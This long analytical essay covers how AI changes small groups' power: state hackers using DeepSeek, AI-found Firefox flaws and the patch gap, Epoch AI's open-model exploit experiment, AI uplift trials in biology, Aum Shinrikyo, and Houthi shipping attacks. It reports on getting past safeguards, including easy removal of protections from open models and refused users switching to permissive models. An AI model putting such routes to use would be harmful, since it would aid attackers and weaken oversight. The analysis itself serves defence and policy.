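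More experienced hackers make the same choice. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malware. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write attack code and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's network. A third used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system, though the researchers could not always tell which model a group had used.

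Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. They want Western models too, but the safeguards on those take much more effort to get around. Low cost also matters. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving the stronger Kimi K3, and think it is too expensive for hackers to run.

The doubling is a rough measure of what AI added. TeamT5 counted attacks whether or not they succeeded, and it compared the groups with their own past, so the increase may also reflect more staff, more orders or better detection by TeamT5. If AI accounts for most of the increase, it gave these groups about twice the volume, far less than if it had let one person do a whole team's work. The groups already had skilled staff, so they may have had less to gain than a beginner.

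A weaker model can be the better buy for a hacker. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, an average task cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempted break-in cost the same as one of those tasks, $1,000 would buy about 3,570 attempts with DeepSeek or 80 with Opus. At invented success rates of 1 per cent for DeepSeek and 10 per cent for Opus, the hacker would get into about 36 targets with DeepSeek and eight with Opus.

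Making many cheap attempts works for an attacker who doesn't mind which victims they get. The operator in Mexico seems to have been partly like that, asking Claude where else government identities might be stored and moving from agency to agency. A group that wants power over a particular state has fewer targets. A country has one tax authority and perhaps a handful of grid operators, and a thousand attempts on the same network would probably alert its owner. For those targets, it is worth paying more for an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, unless the defences are as poor as they were in much of the Mexican government.

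The groups TeamT5 follows work for a state much larger than Taiwan, whose companies they attack. Cheap AI lets a small group attempt more attacks, but it does the same for a government that already employs trained hackers.

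## Firefox: attackers and defenders working on the same flaws

The operator in Mexico got into government systems largely because they were poorly maintained. The Firefox web browser, which about 200 million people use, is a much harder target. Its maker, Mozilla, has a professional security team, and Firefox downloads its own updates, so users only have to restart it. In 2026 Mozilla also had early access to one of the strongest hacking models in existence. Later that year, researchers attacked Firefox with an open-weight model several months behind the best.

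### The defenders start first

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, a model on public sale, to search Firefox for unknown flaws early in 2026. The model found 22 in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, nearly a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025. The researchers then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test version without some of the browser's usual protections. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total. The researchers estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. They thought this advantage for defenders was unlikely to last very long.

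Anthropic released its stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gives them early access so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Mozilla calls its arrangement a collaboration with Anthropic and doesn't mention Glasswing, but the purpose was the same.

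Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. They fixed 423 flaws from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some were 15 or 20 years old and had survived years of automated testing.

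The work still took a lot of people, more than 100 of whom contributed code. Mozilla had already built a system that made a model demonstrate each suspected flaw with a working test, removed duplicates and tracked every fix until it shipped. Mozilla's earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be useful.

Mozilla rated the 180 flaws high-severity because they cause a kind of crash that an attacker might be able to exploit, and it usually doesn't check whether anyone could. Firefox also confines each website to a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the machine, so an attacker who wants to break into the computer normally needs one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out. The engineers saw Mythos Preview repeatedly try to escape by a route that they had closed with an earlier redesign, and it failed each time.

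Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, written when Firefox 150 came out, argues, like Garfinkel and Dafoe, that defenders can eventually find every flaw. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.) Mozilla wrote that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw, and could spend months of expert work looking for one that automated tools had missed. A model that finds everything an expert can find would remove that advantage, and Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed, on the assumption that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

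### What a published fix gives away

That assumption is demanding, partly because Firefox's source code is public. Mozilla's engineers put a fix into the public code before the version containing it reaches users, and they describe it as an ordinary improvement. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to try to work out what was wrong, then attack people still running the old version. Security specialists call the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users the patch gap.

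Published fixes help a lagging attacker most. Searching millions of lines of code for an unknown flaw is hard, and better models are better at it. But once a defender has used a frontier model to find the flaw and has published the fix, the attacker knows roughly where to look.

For a long time the remaining work still took skilled people weeks. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in England in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft had issued the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 published flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, cite both cases. They then tested how far Anthropic's models could shorten the work. (An N-day is a flaw that has become public but that some users haven't yet fixed.)

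The researchers took 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and gave each model the code changes but not the confidential bug reports. Mythos Preview built working attacks for eight of the fixes in roughly 12 hours. It built the first in under an hour, 18 days before that fix reached users. Claude Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The attacks targeted only the JavaScript engine, without the sandbox, so none was a complete attack on Firefox.

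Keeping source code secret didn't prevent this. Mythos Preview worked from 21 fixes to the core of Microsoft Windows, whose code is not public, and built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model caused a crash with 13 of those 14. None of Anthropic's other models completed an attack on Windows. So in June, an outsider who wanted to do this reliably needed a model that Anthropic wasn't selling.

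### Epoch AI's experiment

Less than five months later, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tried it with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

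It succeeded against all six versions the researchers tested, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* ("Open model turns patches into exploits", 2026) notes that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had presented the task as a security exercise.

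A real group would probably pay more than $1,000 for its first success. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the browser's surroundings. The six successes were also not fully independent. Every attack on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, and KIberblick reports that the model found the same one in every attempt. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but they had not shown whether one would work against 159.0.

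The second flaw also gives some reason to doubt Mozilla's optimism. Mozilla's engineers had been searching Firefox with stronger models since February, and an open-weight model still found one they had missed. Kumari reports a similar result from Anthropic's researchers, who used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combine them into an attack that could read a visitor's files.

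The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Epoch doesn't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a better open model might succeed. The researchers also don't claim that open models change the overall balance between attack and defence.

A small group could use the attack to steal files and saved passwords, and perhaps to log in to a ministry's systems as one of its officials. The group would still have to get the right official to visit the page, and a stolen login would give it roughly what the operator in Mexico already had.

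### Months of lag, days of exposure

The simple model described earlier compares g, the months until a group gains a capability, with d, the months a defender needs to install a defence. The comparison favours the defenders for the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring. Mozilla fixed 271 of them in April, and nobody could download GLM-5.3 until the end of August. Anyone who kept Firefox up to date was safe from those flaws about four months before the open model was released.

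A newly published fix starts a much shorter race. The attacker already has a model, so g is the time that model needs to build an attack, which was between 12 and 48 hours in Epoch's tests. The opening is then d minus two days at most, and d depends on how quickly people release and install updates:

| What the defender has to do | Days | Opening if an attack takes two days |
|---|---|---|
| Get a Firefox fix from the public code into a release, early 2026 | 19 (median) | 17 days |
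| Do the same with weekly releases, if each fix goes into the next one | up to 7 | up to 5 days |
| Send a Windows update to 90 per cent of centrally managed devices | 7 | 5 days |
| Force those devices to restart | 11 | 9 days |
| Install an update on the last day of a two-week limit | 14 | 12 days |

The first four figures come from Xiao and colleagues or follow from a weekly schedule. Only a third of British businesses had a policy of meeting the standard in the last row. Delays add up, so if a Firefox fix takes seven days to appear in a release and an office takes another 14 to install it, the opening is 19 days. The Windows rows use the two-day figure from Firefox because Epoch has not tested open-weight models on Windows.

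Weekly releases shorten each window for attack, but the next batch of fixes opens a new one. Epoch's six versions were current for 40 days in total, or just under a week each. An attacker who started work on the day of each release and needed 12 to 48 hours each time would have had a working attack for 70 to 90 per cent of that period, at a total cost of about $6,000.

Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't fixed, but many organisations have reasons to delay updates. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), security teams often test updates first in case they crash something, and many updates require taking a system offline. Medical devices and industrial equipment may have fixed maintenance dates. Epoch's researchers worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months.

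Attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure. According to Digital Today, which cites Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, attackers were using a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed. For a flaw in another program, Marimo, it took 9 hours and 41 minutes. Those attackers may not have needed AI.

### Mozilla changes its schedule

On 29 October, the day Epoch published its report, Mozilla explained how it hopes to make the patch gap less dangerous, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* ("why Mozilla wants to avoid publishing some fixes at the same time"). Mozilla had already found signs that GLM-5.3 could exploit some of the fixes for flaws that stronger models had discovered. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*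 ("A Firefox patch now shows hackers how to break old versions"), reports that in response Mozilla had halved its release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It was also checking new code for flaws and again keeping certain tests secret until the fix shipped, because a test for an old flaw can reveal how to trigger it.

Mozilla also plans to separate fixes for different layers of the browser. Publishing fixes for the code that displays pages and for the sandbox on the same day would give an attacker clues to both halves of an attack, so Mozilla would hold the second fix until most users had installed the first. The second flaw would stay open for longer, which is safe only if nobody else finds it. Mozilla says it doesn't want the scheme to slow its repairs, and it has not announced a start date.

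Staggered fixes would not have stopped Epoch's attacks on the latest versions, because GLM-5.3 found the second flaw without a published clue. They would still make attacks harder, and would work best if Mozilla keeps finding such flaws first.

### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Mozilla used its preparation time, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, about as well as anyone could. It had trained staff, a model that attackers lacked and a way to deliver fixes to every user. Antipov reports that Mozilla believes early access exposed many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

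The Firefox case exposes a weakness in the buffer. The buffer protects a secret capability, but defenders who use that capability well publish a steady stream of fixes, and each fix starts a race, lasting days, between attackers exploiting the flaw and users installing the fix. So a government needs one policy to get strong models to the people who maintain important software, and another to shorten the time between a fix and its installation. Epoch's recommendations mostly concern the second: keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

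In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for a similar priority on broader grounds. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend largely on how people and organisations change. They therefore urge institutional reform, and call societal resilience, roughly a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

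Mozilla's move to weekly updates, a decision about scheduling and staff, is good evidence that resilience matters. A slower-moving organisation with the same model would have left its users exposed for longer. Resilience also includes recovering from harm that no patch prevents. A tax authority with tested backups can restore its records after an intruder erases them, whichever model the intruder used. But the 271 repairs in April depended on early access to a frontier model, so resilience can't replace that access where the flaws are still unknown.

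### Will there be enough time?

Each new frontier model may find flaws that the previous one missed. Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox, and within a few months Mythos Preview had found 271 more. Some of the increase came from Mozilla's extra effort and better tools, but Mozilla says better models also improved every stage of its search. According to jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, and the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5. If open models stay four to seven months behind, anyone could download a model of Astra's strength in early 2027.

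Mozilla argues that the supply of flaws will run out. It may, but the October figures don't yet show it. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* ("167 flaws closed in Firefox 159, 41 reported by OpenAI") counts 108 high-severity flaws among the 167. The total isn't comparable with earlier ones because Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for every memory flaw its staff find. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) adds that software companies need not publish the flaws they find themselves, so a long list can simply mean that a company discloses more. Antipov's figure is better for following the trend. Since February, Mozilla has shipped over seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. That could mean the supply of flaws is shrinking quickly or that it is very large. Developers also keep adding new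 code, and Mozilla warns that AI-written programs could become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply faster than anyone finds them.

Slow institutions are a more immediate problem. A researcher who finds a flaw customarily gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before going public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand argues that this custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw. Epoch's experiment supports him on this point. GLM-5.3 kept finding the same unpublished flaw, so any group that ran the same model on the same code might well have found it too.

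The volume of fixes makes the delays worse. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were all fixing near-record numbers of flaws or speeding up their releases in May, according to Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026). An office that tests every update before installing it has more to test in less time.

### The PHP emergency

In October a much larger group of defenders had to act quickly to protect sites that use PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before sites were repaired, and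 according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Five days is too short to declare success, and the lack of reported mass attacks could reflect quick patching, the temporary restrictions or a lack of interest. Still, many separate organisations were able to respond quickly, at least when the danger was front-page news.

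The episode also helps to distinguish damage from leverage. Fear of an attack was enough to make large organisations restrict their own services, though nobody had made a demand. A small group might hope to use such fear against a government, but it would have to convince the government that it held a real flaw. A convincing demonstration would give defenders something to study, and the threat would end once they installed a fix. A software flaw is therefore a poor basis for lasting leverage, except against systems whose owners can't repair them for months.

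### Defenders without the best model

Many governments never get the early access that Mozilla had. Programmes like Glasswing let a company decide whom to help first, and in June foreign customers lost Anthropic's best models overnight. These governments still benefit when Mozilla fixes flaws in a browser their officials use. They get much less help with software that only they use, such as a tax portal or a land registry, because no foreign company is likely to search it for flaws.

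They could do some of this themselves. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) predicted that organisations would use AI agents to find and repair flaws without waiting for the supplier. Mozilla's engineers recommend starting with simple instructions and whatever modern model is available, and they used publicly available models to find serious flaws before they had Mythos Preview. A ministry that ran GLM-5.3 on its own software would have the same model as the attackers, plus the advantage of being able to read source code that outsiders usually can't see.

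When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2, they needed only a model that would do the work, not the best one. But they work with open models for a living, and a ministry without such people would have to hire them before the next emergency.

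## Aum Shinrikyo and the tests of AI help with biological weapons

Mozilla can send users a fix within days of learning about a flaw in Firefox, but even a rushed vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Biological weapons are therefore the usual example of a harm that a better AI model in defenders' hands would not prevent. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several people who work on biological risks point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, as the kind of group AI might help.

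### The sect and its weapons

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in the 1980s and taught that the end of the world was near. By the early 1990s he had thousands of followers, including graduates in science and medicine. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the sect turned to more violent methods after it failed to win influence in elections. It set up a weapons laboratory in 1990, made large amounts of a bacterial toxin and sprayed it from trucks near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American military bases. The toxin was harmless because it had been crudely produced, and nobody noticed the attacks. The sect then turned to anthrax, which members released over a neighbourhood in 1993. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but nobody was injured.

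The sect had money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the sect's failure as a sign that biological weapons are much harder to make than many people had claimed. Bleek notes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not deter the sect.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The police at first suspected a local man who had called for help. On 20 March 1995, when Aum's leaders expected a police raid, members released sarin on three Tokyo underground lines during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

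Two days later the police raided the sect's premises, and in May they arrested Asahara. A court stripped Aum of its legal status as a religious organisation. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018 and still keeps the small successor groups under surveillance. The sect had done terrible damage, but it made no demands and denied responsibility for the attack.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

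Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Their study is the main source for why the biological programme failed while the chemical one worked. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, put part of the difference down to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Growing bacteria, he said at the report's launch, takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) records the remark. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the think tank that published the study.)

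Aum is a single case and cannot prove the point, since the sect may simply have had better chemists than biologists. But if Danzig is right, its money could pay for equipment and textbooks but could not give its members the judgement to see that a batch had gone wrong.

AI could weaken this barrier if a model can put a specialist's judgement into words when a beginner needs it. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments already rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It cites people who did difficult technical work without formal training, such as the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives in 2011. That example is weak evidence about biology, because making explosives is closer to following a recipe, which Aum could also do.

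### Trials with beginners

According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 was beating 94 per cent of virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether such a model helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

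The study had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, who could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people), with the models' usual filters on biological requests removed. Participants got safety training but no technical instruction. Their tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

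Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them succeeded, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further than the others at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a hindrance) to 2.6.

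The models helped most with step-by-step instructions. They did badly on a task that required analysing genetic sequences and recommending materials, and they often made errors that beginners could not recognise. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Aum's biologists did not have YouTube, so some of the difficulties they faced may have eased before chatbots were available.

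So few participants finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence against a dramatic effect in the summer of 2025, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

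AI substantially helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners who answered questions and wrote code about biology with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The reported improvement of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. Beginners with AI often came close to human experts or beat them.

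| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: score on a virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: score on a test about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: score on a biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |

The gap between the upper and lower rows suggests that the hands-on feel Danzig described still matters. It does not show that AI would have been useless to Aum, which had trained scientists who could spot a bad answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, those who had the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and the trial tested only planning on paper. Nobody seems to have published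 a controlled trial of what AI adds for trained biologists in the lab, which is what a group like Aum would care about.

The models in the laboratory trial are also old. By the summer of 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was level overall with a model OpenAI had released in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. The trial was therefore unintentionally a test of what a lagging system can do, and its result is probably a low estimate of what today's downloadable models can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found a fivefold effect with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

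### Why rank would matter less

Making a known pathogen is a fixed task, so a model past the absolute threshold stays useful however far the frontier moves. But the danger may rise gradually rather than all at once at that threshold. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, stresses that getting information from a model is one small step, and that an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. As an example with invented numbers, if an attack has five stages and a group has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, it succeeds overall 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance at two of the stages to 80 per cent, the group succeeds 8 per cent of the time. For a group that keeps trying, as Aum did, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts would then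 rise from 27 to 57 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to defence. If companies that sell genetic material screened their orders well enough to cut the chance of success at one of the other stages from 50 to 10 per cent, the chance per attempt would fall from 8 to 1.6 per cent, whichever model the group had. Guerra's team proposes barriers of this kind, along with early detection and quick attribution of any attack. Frontier models can help with defence, for instance by speeding up vaccine design, so a lead in AI keeps some value, though how much depends on what a state has built with it before the attack.

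Early detection would have mattered in the 1990s. The sect could keep trying partly because nobody noticed its first attacks.

### What developers and evaluators say of open models

Open models had caught up with closed ones on written tests by August 2025. That month, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI also trained the open model for dangerous biological tasks, as an attacker might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the resulting model still did worse than o3, which was itself below the level the company counts as high risk.

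Guerra's team tested several open models in 2026, found them comparable to frontier models, and removed their safeguards easily and cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says such safeguards are easy to remove, but adds that many users will lack the skill or motive to do so. This offers little reassurance about a sect with its own scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

Some developers still sound relaxed about this risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, rates the model's effect on biological weapons as "Limited" compared with other open models. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one release makes things worse. But if developers repeat it with each release, the overall risk can climb, because each can say that its model adds little to the last one. The report also gives Beam's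 rate of refusing or deflecting harmful requests as 88.9 per cent, but that figure no longer applies once someone retrains the model.

For that reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes assessing an open model by what a well-funded group could do with it after training it further, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model. Few developers do anything similar. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models and found that one met all four of its proposed standards and most met none.

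Some people who are refused help by the best models appear to use weaker or more permissive ones instead. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company's filters kept a bird flu researcher from using its strongest models, so the researcher used weaker ones for several weeks. In another case, after Claude refused requests, a middleman's platform sent them to more permissive models. Anthropic could not say that any of these people meant harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

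On the evidence so far, open models have not yet enabled beginners to make biological weapons. Nobody has shown that this holds for current open models or for users with training.

### Does killing win concessions?

A group that acquired the means to kill thousands would still have to use them to gain power. Abrahms (2006) tested whether terrorism works by examining all 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups achieved 7 per cent of their 42 stated aims, or about three. Those that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed.

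His explanation is that people judge an attacker's aims by the results of the attack. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, and the government sees no point in bargaining with it. openDemocracy gives the example of al-Qaida, which said it wanted American forces out of the Persian Gulf, but most Americans thought it wanted to destroy their way of life, and their government went on the offensive. On this account, mass killing would be the worst way to win a concession.

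Robert Pape, by contrast, linked six of the eleven suicide bombing campaigns he studied to significant policy changes by the state under attack. Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counts small gains as victories. For example, Pape scored Israel's limited withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, though the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 per cent over the period.

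Abrahms's own sample has a weakness too, because it would leave out any group that got what it wanted before 2001 and disbanded, which lowers the success rate. He also excludes campaigns for ransom or prisoners, where a government may find it easier to give way, and he accepts that terrorism often wins attention. His later study, *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012), covers 125 campaigns and again finds that attacks on civilians are less effective. In *Max Abrahms*, an interview with E-International Relations, he grants that a handful of attacks on civilians led to appeasement.

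All this research concerns bombs and guns. A group that could kill a million people might frighten a government into concessions that no bomber has won. Such a group would also give every other government a strong reason to help hunt it down.

### A threat nobody can check

Coercion works best before the weapon is used, while the victim still has something to save. The group must then convince the state that it has the weapon, which hoaxers can also claim. Suppose one in 1,000 people who make this claim are telling the truth, and a group sends evidence that a real owner is ten times as likely as a hoaxer to have. The chance that the threat is real is still only about 1 per cent. A government would be foolish to ignore that, but it would probably search for the group instead of obeying it, since giving in to one threat encourages others. Better evidence, such as a sample, would help investigators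 work out who made the weapon and where. A demonstration attack would prove that the group has the weapon, but it would also start a manhunt.

AI might make it easier for a group with no weapon to bluff. If anyone could download a capable model, officials might come to believe that one claimant in 50 was telling the truth. The same evidence would then raise the chance that a given claim was true to 17 per cent.

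The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat only coerces if the victims expect to be spared if they comply. The Houthis, whose coercion partly worked, could visibly stop firing at ships. But a government that gave in to twenty people with a hidden laboratory could not check that they had destroyed every sample, and the group could download the model again the next day.

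## The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis are an armed Islamist movement from the mountains of northern Yemen. They seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and now rule the north-west, where most Yemenis live, although most foreign governments still recognise the government they expelled. Iran arms them. They have soldiers, tax offices and bunkers, so they are far stronger than the hypothetical group of twenty people with a downloaded model. They are still much weaker than the states they have fought, and have worse weapons.

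### Attacks on merchant ships

On 19 November 2023, six weeks into the war in Gaza, the Houthis hijacked a cargo ship linked to Israel and took its crew prisoner. They then fired drones and missiles at other ships, and said they would stop when Israel ended the war and its blockade of Gaza. Their coast lies beside the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 30 kilometres wide that ships use to reach the Suez Canal from the south.

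The trade newspaper Lloyd's List counted 99 attacks and hijackings up to the end of September 2025, about one a week (Schuler, 2026, *Suez Canal Traffic Stalls at 60% Below Normal*). The Houthis sank four ships and killed nine sailors. The first attacks hardly affected traffic through the Suez Canal, but from January 2024 quarterly tonnage was 51 to 64 per cent below the 2023 level, as shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead.

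The attacks affected trade far more than the number of damaged ships would suggest. About 31 ships a day still used the strait, or roughly 21,000 over the period, so the Houthis attacked about one in 200. Even a small chance of losing a ship and its crew persuaded owners to take a longer route. Insurance also made the Red Sea route more expensive. Before the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, cover cost about 0.5 per cent of a ship's value, or $500,000 for a ship worth $100 million.

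Egypt lost the most money, though it was not a party to the conflict. Its income from the Suez Canal fell from $10.2 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024 (Salman, 2026, *Suez Canal recovery is critical to global trade and economic growth*). Fear kept ships away even after the attacks stopped, and in January 2026, more than three months after the last one, canal traffic was still 60 per cent below its 2023 level.

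### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Small Wars Journal's *The Houthi Model* (2025) puts the price of the Houthis' Iranian-designed attack drones at about $35,000 each. An SM-2, one of the missiles American destroyers fire at them, costs roughly $2 million, about 57 times as much. In January 2025 the US Navy said its ships had fired 120 SM-2s and 80 newer SM-6s in the Red Sea over 15 months. At roughly $4 million per SM-6, the 200 missiles cost about $560 million.

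The price comparison exaggerates the defenders' problem because it leaves out the damage an interceptor prevents. If a drone has a 10 per cent chance of destroying a $100 million ship, shooting it down with a $2 million missile prevents an expected loss of $10 million. The United States can also afford $560 million. It had more trouble replacing the missiles, since its factories were making only about 125 SM-6s a year. In *An America-First Approach in Yemen*, Wermenbol, a former American intelligence official, recalls that military planners worried the fighting was using up weapons they might need in the Pacific.

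Defenders can change the cost ratio, too. In 2025 American jets began shooting down drones with guided rockets that cost about as much as the drones. The American military has also set up a squadron of its own cheap attack drones in the Middle East.

Even a good defence lets some weapons through. The Gulf Research Center, a think tank in Riyadh, put Saudi Arabia's interception rate in the fighting of 2026 at more than 92 per cent. At that rate, if the Houthis launched 100 drones at $35,000 each, about eight would get through. The attack would cost $3.5 million, or about $440,000 for each drone that arrived. An attacker who can spend that much every week can keep a city afraid indefinitely, though ballistic missiles cost more.

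### The American air campaign

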